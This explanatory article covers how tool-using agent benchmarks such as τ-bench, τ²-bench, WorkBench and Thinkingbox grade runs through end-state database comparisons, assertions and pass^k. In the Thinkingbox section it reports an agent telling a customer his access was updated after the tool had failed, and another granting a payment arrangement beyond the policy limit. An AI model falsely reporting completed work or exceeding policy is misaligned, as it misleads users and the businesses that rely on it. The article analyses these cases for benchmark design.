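# Reference answers and end-state checks as ground truth in tool-using agent benchmarks

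## What counts as ground truth when an agent acts through tools?

A tool-using agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it either sends a message or makes a tool call, which is a request to run a function with given arguments, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Companies use these agents for customer service and office work, and researchers measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. The rule compares the agent's work with the benchmark's ground truth, a description of the correct result that somebody wrote before the test. For a service agent, the ground truth may describe the company's database after the work, what the customer should have been told, or the steps the agent should have taken. The same work can match one of these descriptions and not another, so the choice between them partly determines what the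 score means.

### The parts of a simulated service domain

Most of these benchmarks build a small artificial business. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has two, an online shop and an airline desk, and many later benchmarks follow its layout. (Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released the current version, τ³-bench, in March 2026.) An invented request shows what each part of the layout does. Dana bought a kettle for $40, opened it and did not like it. She wants a refund and wants to know how much she will get.

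The database holds the shop's records: Dana's account, her order, the price, the delivery date, and the card she paid with. Its contents at a given moment are its state. Neither the agent nor the customer can access the database directly. The agent uses tools, some of which only read from it (find the order) while others write to it (record a refund). In τ-bench each tool is an ordinary Python function, so the same call on the same state always has the same effect.

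The agent also receives a policy, the written rules of the business. Suppose the kettle shop takes back opened goods within 30 days, keeps 10 percent of the price, refunds only to the original card, and requires the agent to describe the refund and get a clear yes before making it. Dana should therefore get $36. The tools enforce some policy rules in code. In τ-bench, for example, a call with a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile returns an error. Other rules are only in the policy document, so the agent has to apply them itself. The kettle shop's refund tool would accept either $40 or $36, and the agent must work out the right amount. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which presents a test environment for business workflows, makes the same distinction between operations the system can carry out and those the policy allows.

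Dana, the simulated user, is a second language model. It works from a private instruction, such as "You are Dana. You want to return the kettle you opened. Ask how much you will get back. Refuse store credit." It receives only the agent's messages, so it cannot detect when the agent announces a refund it never made.

Each task has an annotation that the agent never sees. It contains the simulated user's instruction and the correct result, which here consists of one reference action (refund $36 for the kettle to Dana's card) and one piece of information for the customer ("36.00"). The documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, reproduces a real annotation from τ³-bench. In that task, a customer, Emma Kim, wants to cancel a flight reservation and expects a refund. The list of reference actions is empty, so the correct end state is the unchanged database. The annotation also includes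 a plain English sentence saying that the agent should refuse the cancellation. However, its last field lists only the database and the communicated information as checks that count towards the score, so an annotation can contain a requirement that has no effect on the result.

An episode is one run through the task. The benchmark resets the database, the simulated user makes its request, and the exchange continues until the simulated user emits a stop signal or the agent reaches a limit (30 actions in τ-bench). The grader, the program that gives the verdict, runs only after the episode ends. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), for example, the grader stays outside the conversation and compares databases afterward.

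A grader has two kinds of evidence. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of messages and tool calls, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

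### Why an ordinary answer key does not work

A multiple-choice grader compares one letter with another, but an agent can handle Dana's refund correctly in many ways. It may find her by email address or by name and postcode. It may look at the order before or after it asks any questions, and it may mention the 10 percent deduction early or late. The simulated user's wording also varies, because its language model samples words at random, so two runs of the same agent on the same task rarely read alike. A grader that required one particular conversation would fail almost every correct run.

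Requiring a particular list of tool calls is less strict but has the same defect. Anthropic's engineers describe a common instinct to check for specific calls in a specific order. They found this too rigid because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate, and they recommend usually grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

In *MobilePA-Bench*, a benchmark for phone assistants, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree that exact path matching can reject valid plans, but they point out that checking the final state can miss required operations and messages to the user. For example, the kettle task requires the agent to tell Dana that she will get $36 and to ask for her consent, and neither action changes the database.

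A task may also have more than one acceptable end state. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a framework for building benchmarks from state checks, gives each task a set of acceptable final states and counts the agent as successful if it finishes in any of them. An acceptable state must include the requested changes and preserve relevant existing data. If only one state is acceptable, the grader can compare two databases. If the shop also offered store credit and Dana did not mind which she got, at least two states would be acceptable. The annotator would then have to list them, test for a property they share, or rewrite Dana's instruction to rule one out, as her refusal of store credit does.

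### Five kinds of reference

Benchmark designers have settled on a handful of things to compare the agent's work with.

| Kind of reference | What the grader examines | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Full target state | The whole database at the end | The conversation, the reads, the route taken |
| Assertions on chosen properties | A few named facts about the end state | Every record that no assertion names |
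| Reference answer | The agent's messages to the user | Whether the database agrees with the messages |
| Reference actions, matched directly | The tool calls and their arguments | Equally good calls that the annotator did not list |
| Rules on how the agent did the work | Order of steps, required look-ups, forbidden calls | Whether the result is right |

The first two rows differ in how they treat side effects. Suppose the agent refunds the kettle correctly but also cancels Dana's order for a toaster. An assertion that the kettle order shows a $36 refund still passes. A comparison with the full target state fails, because the toaster order is not cancelled in the target. The full comparison is also more likely to fail over harmless differences, such as a differently worded note on the order.

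Reference actions have two easily confused uses. A benchmark may replay them on a fresh copy of the database to produce the target state, so an agent that reaches the same state through different calls passes. The benchmark may instead look for the reference actions themselves in the agent's record, and then the same agent can fail. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, lists the second use as "action matching", in which the grader verifies that every call in the reference solution occurs somewhere in the episode.

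Rules about how the agent does the work cover what the end state cannot show. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, describes two examples. ToolSandbox, an earlier benchmark, scores intermediate states and the order in which the agent reaches them. A method named Near-Miss checks whether the agent made the reads required by the policy before changing anything. In Dana's case, the agent should look up the delivery date before refunding. If it skips the look-up but the refund happens to fall within the 30 days, the database still ends up in the correct state. Rules can also forbid certain calls, and the designer has to decide whether a failed attempt counts as a violation. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark built around customer-relations software, attempting a prohibited call breaks the rule even when the tool rejects it.

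Few benchmarks rely on one kind alone. τ-bench multiplies a verdict on the database by a verdict on the answer. Barres and colleagues offer five criteria and let each task use a subset. In Banerjee and colleagues' version each task declares its own set of checks D, every check c gives 0 or 1, and the verdict is their product:

Y = ∏ c, taken over all c in D.

One failed check makes the product zero, so a polite and accurate reply cannot make up for a missing refund. The product includes only the checks declared for a task, so two tasks in the same benchmark can both be marked "success" after quite different amounts of inspection.

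### False passes, false failures and the two kinds of validity

A grader can make two kinds of error. A false pass occurs when it scores a run as a success although the agent did the task incorrectly. For example, an agent that refunds Dana's $36 without asking for her consent has broken the policy, but a grader that compares only databases passes it. The opposite error, a false failure, occurs when the grader rejects a correct run. This happens if the agent tells Dana "you'll get 36 dollars back" and the grader searches the message for "36.00".

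Suppose that an agent does a share p of its runs correctly, that the grader passes a share a of the bad runs, and that it fails a share b of the good ones. The reported score is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

If an agent succeeds on 60 percent of runs (p = 0.6), and the grader passes 15 percent of bad runs (a = 0.15) and fails 10 percent of good ones (b = 0.1), the agent's score is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. This matches its true success rate, but 12 of every 100 verdicts are wrong, six in each direction. The errors cancel only at that success rate. With the same grader, an agent that never succeeds scores 0.15 and one that always succeeds scores 0.90, so the scores overstate weak agents, understate strong ones and narrow the gap between them. Under a strict product, where a run must pass every check, each new check can catch bad runs that the others miss, but it can also fail more good runs. Four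 checks that each wrongly fail 2 percent of good runs, independently of one another, together fail nearly 8 percent.

Errors may also lie in the task itself. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out an Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they drew up from a survey of 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. It rests on two conditions:

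- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity: a positive result from the grader truly indicates that the agent did the task.

A score is evidence of ability only if both conditions hold, so success at the task must reflect ability and the verdict must reflect success. The first condition fails if the kettle shop's refund tool calculates the 10 percent deduction itself, because an agent can then refund the right amount without having read the policy. The grader is correct to pass the refund, but the pass is no longer evidence that the agent can follow rules. (The checklist also counts passes through such shortcuts as false positives, a wider use of the term than the one above.) The first condition also fails if a bug makes the tool reject every refund, since no agent can then succeed, however able.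 The second condition fails if the grader accepts any message that contains "36.00", because an agent can then pass by reciting every price in the shop.

Designers can test a task and its grader with a reference solution, a known set of actions that passes every check. This proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one right answer, but not that it accepts every right answer. Anthropic's standard for task wording is that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on a run.

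### Scoring repeated runs

Because agents and simulated users both vary from run to run, a single episode is weak evidence of how dependable an agent is. Researchers who test code generation often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. This measure suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. The shop's agent, however, has to get Dana's refund right the first time, and do the same for thousands of customers like her. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks.

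To estimate either number, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Write C(x, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from x. Then

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Take one task with 8 runs, 6 successes and k = 2. There are C(8, 2) = 28 pairs of runs. In C(6, 2) = 15 of them both runs succeeded, so pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. In just one pair did both runs fail, so pass@2 is 27/28, or about 0.96. For k = 1 both formulas give the plain success rate, 6/8. (Squaring 6/8 would give 0.56 for pass^2. That estimate runs slightly high on average, because chance variation in c inflates the square, and counting pairs removes the bias.)

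Pass^2 is computed for each task and then averaged over tasks, so agents with the same success rate can have different pass^2 scores. An agent that always solves one task and never solves another has a success rate and a pass^2 of 0.5. An agent that solves each of the two tasks half the time has the same success rate, but its pass^2 is 0.25.

Repeating runs also changes how much grading errors affect the score. If a grader wrongly fails 5 percent of good runs at random, a perfect agent has a success rate of 0.95 but a pass^8 of about 0.66, and the missing third looks just like unreliability in the agent. A mistake in the reference, by contrast, is the same in every run. If the annotator had forgotten the deduction and written $40 into Dana's target state, an agent that correctly refunded $36 would fail all 8 runs and any further ones.

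## How does a benchmark check that the final database is right?

The first tests of tool use mostly used a program to check a model's calls against a list of the calls it should make, which an annotator had written. NVIDIA's *Function Calling Evaluation*, a page of documentation for its testing software, gives an example in which a user asks for the weather in San Francisco and New York. The model has a function that takes a city and, optionally, a unit of temperature. The reference consists of two calls, one per city.

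Correct calls can differ in their raw text. A model may request New York first, or it may state the unit "celsius", which the function would have used anyway. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* therefore parses each call into an abstract syntax tree and compares the function's name, the argument names and their values. The checker does not have to run the functions, so the method extends easily to thousands of them. It suits requests that largely determine the call. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a simplified port by the UK AI Security Institute, lists three generations of the leaderboard and over a dozen datasets, and the later ones include tasks with several steps and a changing state.

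Longer tasks run into the rigidity that Anthropic's engineers describe, yet most evaluators of an agent's steps still rely on a single reference path, according to *DynSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating agents step by step. The differences that fail a correct run can be tiny. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system that generates practice environments for training agents, points out that independent look-ups can come in any order, and that a parameter such as the maximum number of search results can vary between equally valid runs. Its designers still kept call matching as one part of the training reward:

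R = α · R_traj + (1 − α) · R_state − γ · P_length

Here R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match the reference calls, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length penalizes long sequences of calls. With α = 0.5, an agent that reaches the right state with calls that half match the reference gets 0.75 before the penalty. Partial credit can help training, because a model that never finishes a task still learns something from its better attempts. It would be an odd way to score a benchmark, because one correct run would rank below another for using different calls from the reference.

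### Comparing databases instead of calls

*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) proposed ignoring how the agent reaches the final database state. It simulates an office with five databases (a calendar, an email account, website statistics, customer records and a project board), 26 tools and 690 tasks. One of these asks the agent to create a task for Sam on the "Front end" board. The reference solution is a single call. In the published run, the agent first writes "Front End", with a capital E, and the tool returns an error saying that no such board exists but that "Front end" does. The agent then repeats the call with the right name.

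The agent made two calls where the reference has one, and one of the two has a wrong argument. A program that matches calls detects both differences, but one that compares databases passes the run because the final database has one new task, on the right board and assigned to Sam.

To know the correct databases in advance, Styles and colleagues wrote the tasks as templates and paired every template with a function that computes the outcome. For "cancel my next meeting with Carlos", the function looks up the next meeting with Carlos and removes it. Each of the 69 templates yields ten tasks. The comparison then covers all five databases, including the ones that the request never mentions, which makes it possible to separate failures that did damage from failures that did not. Asked to cancel the next meeting with Nadia, the agent deleted a different event, which counts as a side effect. Asked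 to cancel all of Tuesday's meetings, it searched on the wrong date, found none and changed nothing. Both runs fail, but only one of them has lost somebody a meeting. (The best agent of the time, built on GPT-4, completed 43 percent of the tasks.)

Under this method, a run can pass despite a mistake only if the mistake leaves no trace in the final database. The rejected call for the "Front End" board wrote nothing. If the agent had instead emailed the wrong colleague and then the right one, the extra email would have stayed in the database and the run would have failed. How much an agent can repair also depends on its tools. The environment in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* has no operation that restores an earlier state, so one wrong write there fails the run, whatever the agent does afterwards.

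### The τ-bench reward, step by step

In WorkBench, the user makes one request and the agent acts, with no conversation. Yao and colleagues extended the database comparison to tasks with a simulated user and a policy. Their annotators listed the reference writes to the database, rather than writing a function or a target database, and the grader carries out those writes to produce the target state.

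1. The benchmark loads a fresh copy of the database, and the agent works on it until the conversation ends.
2. The grader loads another fresh copy and runs the reference writes on it, in the annotator's order. The result is the target state.
3. The grader computes a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the contents change. If the fingerprints agree, r_action is 1, otherwise 0.
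4. The grader searches the agent's messages for every piece of information that the annotation requires. If all are there, r_output is 1, otherwise 0. (This is a plain text search, and a weak test of an answer.)
5. The reward is r = r_action × r_output.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to make such benchmarks broader and harder, also defines the target as the state that a "gold" sequence of tool calls produces. Replaying those calls to create the target means that nobody has to write out a database with hundreds of orders, and the annotator can be sure that the tools can reach the target. The tools also fill in the consequences of each write, such as a changed order status, in the same way on both copies of the database. But a bug in a write tool also affects both copies, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

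Replay needs a real database and tools that behave identically every time, and these take a lot of work to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) proposes using a language model to simulate the tools instead. A language model also infers from the tool calls what the database would contain and keeps a running record of it. After the conversation, a model acting as judge decides whether the record satisfies the expected final state. This replaces an exact comparison with a model's judgement, and an error in the record can produce a wrong verdict even if the agent and the judge make no mistakes.

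### The case of Mei Davis

In the τ-bench paper's example task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, who lives in postcode 80217. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest available versions. Her instructions are to mention the return and the exchange together. If she can have only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also described as in debt, sad and very brief.

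All three items belong to one delivered order. Under the shop's rules, requesting either a return or an exchange moves the order out of the "delivered" status and rules out the other, so Mei has to choose.

An agent that handles this well finds her by name and postcode and reads the order. It looks up the other versions of the pet bed and the chair and adds up the price differences. Returning the bottle would refund $54.04, while the two exchanges together would save $41.64. The agent tells her both numbers and that she can choose only one. She picks the return. The agent asks her to confirm, then makes the only write of the episode, a return request for the bottle with the refund going to her credit card.

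The annotation contains that one write, with the order number, the item number and the card, and two strings, "54.04" and "41.64". The grader runs the write on its fresh copy. In the resulting target, Mei's order has the status "return requested", with the bottle and the card recorded next to it, and every other record is as it was. Different endings to the conversation then score like this:

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | r |
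|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle and states both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle and states only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanges the bed and the chair and states both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle, cancels another customer's order and states both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States both amounts and changes nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The look-ups don't enter the calculation, but the agent has to get the arithmetic right because the two strings and the choice between return and exchange depend on it.

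### Why there can be only one right outcome

Mei's wishes are oddly precise, and Dana refuses store credit, because the policy, the database and the customer's instruction must together leave exactly one permitted end state. If Mei didn't prefer the larger saving, the simulated user might pick the return in one run and the exchange in the next, and the agent would fail whenever Mei chose the exchange.

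Annotators rarely write an instruction that allows only one result on the first attempt, because someone with one solution in mind easily overlooks others. Yao and colleagues therefore worked in rounds. They drafted an instruction, let an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo attempt the task, read the conversation, and rewrote the instruction where it allowed a different result. They then ran each of the 115 shop tasks more than 40 times, for a total of at least 4,600 conversations, and examined the tasks with low success rates.

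Trials of this kind expose only the ambiguities that the trial agent runs into. A later, more capable agent may find a permitted solution that GPT-4 Turbo never tried. Some ambiguities also remained after the process. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports shop instructions to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several on file.

Newer benchmarks ensure a single outcome in other ways. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) presents UI-TAU Bench, in which the agent generates a small on-screen form for the user instead of asking questions in text. A language model, Claude Opus 5, drafts the tasks. Given a customer and a goal, it looks up the relevant records and constructs a complete reference write, so the goal is fully specified. It then writes the customer's request, leaving out two or three of the write's arguments in moderately ambiguous tasks and four or five in highly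 ambiguous ones. Internal identifiers are hidden as well. The evaluated agent has to recover the missing values from the database or the simulated user. The construction process runs the reference write to verify its effect, and two human annotators check, among other things, that the request does not reveal the hidden values. They agreed on about 94 percent of cases. A run counts as a success only if it produces exactly the reference state.

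Requiring a single correct outcome limits which tasks a benchmark can include. For example, a shop assistant who may offer an annoyed customer a voucher of "up to $20" has many acceptable choices. An annotator can either change the rule to "$20", which means the task no longer tests discretion, or leave the case out.

### What identity catches and what it punishes

An identity test catches missing changes, such as a forgotten refund; wrong changes, such as a refund to the wrong card; and extra changes, such as the cancelled toaster order. The annotator does not have to anticipate these errors, because every record that the reference answer does not change must stay as it was.

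For the same reason, trivial differences also fail a run. If an agent books a flight with one checked bag and the reference booking has none, the run fails because the reservations differ, even though the bag is within the customer's free allowance and the customer can leave it at home. If a refund tool requires a reason in the agent's own words, a run will match the reference only by luck. The order of correct actions can matter too. If the system numbers new records as they arrive, an agent that makes two bookings in the opposite order from the reference swaps their numbers.

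Designers deal with most of this before grading. They can give tools a fixed list of reasons instead of a text field, or freeze the clock so that all runs have the same timestamps. Styles and colleagues put the wording into the request. One of their tasks asks the agent to schedule a meeting called "Urgent Analytics Update" if website traffic has fallen, and otherwise to send an email whose full text the user provides. This makes the comparison exact, but the task doesn't test whether the agent can compose an email.

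### Do wrong writes cause most failures?

Cuadron and colleagues used the division between reads and writes to ask whether all of an agent's actions contribute equally to failure on τ-bench. For each task, they took a successful run as a reference and measured how far every other run deviated from it, separately for writes and reads. The deviation is the difference in number, so if the reference run made two writes and another run made three, the write deviation is 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each unit of deviation multiplies the odds of success.

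| Model | Domain | Runs | Odds multiplied by, per write | Odds multiplied by, per read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 690 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 297 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Shop | 345 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | Airline | 297 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Shop | 690 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Airline | 297 | 0.04 | 0.81 |

Each extra or missing write cuts the odds of success by 87 to 96 percent at the airline desk and by 55 to 92 percent in the shop. (The paper's abstract swaps the two domains.) Each extra or missing read cuts the odds by at most 19 percent, and in three of the six rows the effect of reads is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If an agent would otherwise succeed 80 percent of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. At the largest effects, one deviating write multiplies those odds by 0.04, which lowers them to 0.16 to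 1, or about 14 percent, while one deviating read multiplies them by 0.81, which lowers them to 3.24 to 1, or about 76 percent.

Much of this contrast follows from the scoring rule. A τ-bench run succeeds only if its final database is identical to the target. A run with one more write than a successful run has usually changed something it should have left alone, so it fails. An extra read cannot change the database, so it can do harm only indirectly, for instance by cluttering the conversation until the agent loses track. If the grader matched calls instead, an extra read would also fail the run, and the last column of the table would look very different.

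The rule does not explain every result, because some runs with a different number of writes evidently pass. If they always failed, the factors would be close to zero, and 0.45 is far from that. These runs may pass because a tool rejected the extra write or because the agent made one change in two calls. The regression also misses a good part of the damage that bad writes do. For example, an agent that makes exactly one refund, but to the wrong card, has a write deviation of zero and still fails. A skipped look-up may also be the real cause of a wrong write, in which case the regression attributes the failure to the write.

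Cuadron and colleagues also tested an intervention, which is better evidence than a correlation. Before each write, their safeguard asks the user to confirm and reminds the agent of the main rules. It also trims old material from the conversation. The safeguard raised Qwen3-Thinking's scores in both domains on a corrected version of the benchmark. Writes made up only 15 to 18 percent of that model's steps, so the extra confirmations interrupt few of them. But the three measures were tested together, and the score again depended on whether two databases were identical. Writes plausibly deserve the most scrutiny in a real business too, where a refund is harder to reverse than a look-up. The regression does not establish this, because it measures importance with a grader that only writes can affect.

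### Golden states in current practice: Thinkingbox

The basic approach has changed little since 2024, but the simulated businesses have grown. For example, *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a recent paper mostly by researchers at Microsoft, presents Thinkingbox, a test environment for business workflows. It has 507 tasks set in five invented companies: an online retailer, a hotel booking service, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The hotel domain alone has 17 database tables, 38 tools and a policy of nearly 3,700 words, and a typical task there takes about nine actions.

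Each task has one correct final database state, called the golden state, and the grader compares its hash with that of the agent's final database. If the hashes differ, the grader lists the fields that don't match. For 477 tasks, the grader uses only this comparison. For the other 30, a language model also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message, such as whether it kept a hotel's confidential classification secret. Reviewers inspected every task individually and revised or dropped those whose policy supported conflicting outcomes, so the single-outcome requirement is as strict as in τ-bench.

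Some of the printed failures illustrate the three sorts of error. A bank employee with read-only access to a system asks for write access. The tool returns an error because he already has some access, but the agent still tells him that it has updated his access. The grader finds that the new access record and a support ticket are missing. An insurance customer asks for more time to pay. Her record already has two payment arrangements in twelve months, which is the limit, but the agent grants a third. All its calls succeed, and the database ends up with one arrangement too many. In the shop, a parcel is stuck in transit. The agent marks the customer's ticket as solved, but in the golden state the ticket is on hold until the carrier responds.

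The printed runs also show how the designers handled trivial differences. One golden state includes the time of a ticket's last change, to the second. An agent could not reliably match that time with a real clock, but in these runs the sandbox stamps every new ticket 13:00:05 and every updated ticket 13:00:10, however long the agent took. In runs that passed, the agents described the tickets in their own words, so the comparison evidently does not cover those descriptions.

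Checking the final database catches many failures that a glance at the conversation would miss. Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 failed. In 85 percent of the failed runs, the agent closed the conversation normally, with a final message and no open question. In 81 percent, it also made at least one write, and 67 percent met all these conditions and had no error in the last tool result. A check that used only these signs would have passed two thirds of the failures. The field-by-field reports show overlapping reasons for failure: 78 percent of the failed runs had a wrong value, 43 percent had an extra record or effect, and 25 percent had a missing one. These percentages assume that the golden states are correct. If the designers overlooked a harmless deviation, it would be counted as a wrong value.

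The authors ran every task 20 times with each of 18 models. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same success rate, but Astra is more consistent. It passes 231 tasks every time and fails 147 every time, so its result varies on only 129. Kimi-K3 has passed almost every task at least once but passes very few every time. A business that can check the result and try again might prefer Kimi-K3, while Astra would be better for a business that has only one attempt per customer.

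For k = 20, the counting formula for pass^k gives exactly the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs, which for GPT-5.4 is 128/507, or 25 percent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports 31 percent for that model because it raises the success rate on each task to the 20th power, which overestimates pass^k. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs contributes 0.36 instead of 0. The paper prefers this estimate because it still separates models on hard tasks, where the counting formula gives them all zero.

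The last column shows that Kimi-K3 reached the golden state at least once in 476 of the 507 tasks, so at least those targets are attainable in an ordinary conversation. Astra never passed 147 tasks, and at least 116 of them are among those 476, so an unreachable target cannot explain its failures there. Astra may lack an ability that these tasks require, or it may consistently read a rule in the policy differently from the annotator. We would expect twenty identical failures in either case, so only someone who reads the policy and the runs can tell which it is.

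## When is it better to check chosen properties of the end state?

Comparing whole databases works well for a shop, where a correct refund leaves one predictable record, but badly for phone troubleshooting. Suppose a customer has no signal because airplane mode is on. The agent tells him to restart the phone, then to switch off Wi-Fi calling, and finally to turn off airplane mode. The phone now works, but Wi-Fi calling is off, while the reference solution leaves it on. A comparison of the whole end state fails this run because of a setting the customer may never notice.

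A benchmark can instead use assertions. An assertion is a small program that tests one property of the end state, such as whether the phone has service, and returns true or false. The grader passes any end state in which all the assertions are true, so a task can have more than one correct outcome.

The drawback is that damage can go unnoticed. Both methods can be seen as versions of one rule. Write Δ for the set of changes that the agent made, R for the changes that the task requires and A for the changes that it allows. A run passes if

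R ⊆ Δ ⊆ A,

that is, if every required change happened and every change that happened is allowed. (Where any of several changes would do, R is a condition on Δ and not a fixed list.) Full identity makes R and A the same: the agent must make exactly the reference changes. Assertions that test only the required changes put no limit on A. The larger A is, the fewer good runs fail and the more damage gets through. Ideally A would contain the harmless changes and nothing else, but somebody has to work out which those are.

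### A world that the agent and the customer both change

The telecom domain of τ²-bench relies on assertions. The agent works for a phone company and has 13 tools for the company's records, which cover four customers, nine lines and five plans. In τ-bench the simulated user could only talk, but here it also has a simulated phone with 30 tools. Half of them read something, such as the status bar, and the rest change something, such as airplane mode. The state of the world consists of the company's records and the phone.

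The agent cannot see the phone, so it has to ask the customer to look. The customer's instructions are to use a tool only when the agent asks, and to report what happened. Some actions on one side also affect the other. For example, if the agent enables roaming for a line in the company's records, the customer's phone can use mobile data abroad.

In a task that Barres and colleagues print in full, a customer reports that his phone has had no service for hours. Airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent finds his account, asks about the phone's status, and has him turn off airplane mode, but there is still no signal. It then has him reseat the SIM card, and the phone shows a full 5G connection. The grader tests a single assertion, that the phone's service status is "connected".

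Such an assertion gives the same result whether the agent or the customer operates the phone. Barres and colleagues also ran the domain's tasks without a customer, giving the agent all the tools, including those on the phone. The success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini when they had to guide a customer instead of working alone.

### Building a task with two faults

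The telecom tasks come from a generator that combines small faults. Each fault is a subtask with three kinds of function:

- Initialization functions create the fault.
- Solution functions repair it, using only tools that the agent or the customer has.
- Assertion functions test whether the final state is acceptable.

Suppose a customer is travelling abroad with airplane mode on and roaming disabled on his line. This combination is an illustration based on the domain's tools and policy.

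| | Airplane mode on | Roaming off |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | Turn airplane mode on (phone) | Disable roaming for the line (company records) |
| Solution | The customer switches airplane mode off | The agent enables roaming for the line |
| Assertion | The phone has service | Mobile data works |

*Banking Data And Task Explorer*, an unsigned guide to the benchmark's public code, describes how the generator turns such parts into a task.

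1. It picks the faults. Faults that exclude each other, or are alternatives, belong to the same group, and the generator takes at most one from each group. Three groups with one, two and two faults would give 2 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 17 combinations, leaving out the one with no fault at all.
2. It starts a clean simulator, sets the customer's name, number and location, and runs the initialization functions. The phone now has no service, and the line has no roaming.
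3. It runs the solution functions, which inspect the broken phone and the records and return the tool calls needed. Each call has a label for who must make it. Here the customer makes one and the agent the other.
4. It joins the two lists of assertions, so the phone must end up with both service and working data.
5. It replays everything in a fresh simulator. The phone must work before the faults go in, and after the faults and the repairs it must pass every assertion.

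Barres and colleagues also verify that the task stays unsolved until all the solution functions have run. In the example, the possible combinations of repairs should come out like this:

| Repairs made | Service | Mobile data | Solved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Airplane mode off | Yes | No | No |
| Roaming enabled | No | No | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If switching off airplane mode were enough to restore mobile data without fixing the roaming fault, the task would count as having two faults but need only one repair. Barres and colleagues use the number of faults as a measure of difficulty, so such tasks would distort that measure.

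These checks establish that the reference solution works and that an unfinished version of it doesn't, but they can't rule out other routes to a pass. This is mostly welcome, because assertions are meant to accept other good solutions. But some routes would avoid the problem instead of solving it, and the task's author has to block those separately. In one mobile data task, for instance, the simulated user's instructions state that he has no access to Wi-Fi, so the agent can't move him onto another network.

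The generator uses 15 groups of faults to produce 2,285 tasks for three kinds of complaint: no service, bad mobile data, and picture messages that won't send. Barres and colleagues sampled 114 of them to balance the kinds of complaint and the number of faults, which ranges from two to nine. The no-service tasks need 2.3 actions on average and the picture-message tasks 6, with a maximum of 12. People refined the faults, the tools and the policy, but they didn't have to write the 2,285 solutions by hand.

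### The five criteria of τ²-bench

Barres and colleagues define their five criteria as follows:

| Criterion | What the grader checks |
|---|---|
| Database check | The whole final database matches the target, as in τ-bench |
| Status assertions | Named conditions hold in the final world, such as "service is connected" |
| Natural-language assertions | A plain English statement about the episode is true, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue" |
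| Communication check | The agent told the user the required information |
| Action matching | Every call in the reference solution occurs in the episode |

According to their paper, telecom uses only status assertions. The public code makes an exception for faults that the agent can't repair, such as a SIM card locked after wrong PIN entries. *Banking Data And Task Explorer* counts 32 tasks in which the agent should transfer the customer to a human, and for these the grader also checks that the agent made the transfer. The SIM card stays locked whether the agent transfers the customer or gives up, so assertions about the phone can't distinguish the two.

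Other implementations may score differently. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a stricter telecom rule that also requires the correct tool calls. The difference in scores seems small, with GPT-5 at 93.9 percent on this version (standard error 2.3 points) and 95.8 percent on the benchmark's own leaderboard. Either the extra requirement rarely changes the result or the code is less strict than the description.

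Scores this high also limit how many good runs the grader can be failing. Every false failure is a failed run, so on the leaderboard false failures can make up at most 4.2 percent of GPT-5's telecom runs. The same model scores 62.5 percent at the airline desk, where the limit is a much less reassuring 37.5 percent. (The models in the original paper scored between 34 and about 50 percent on telecom. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench* page now lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models well.)

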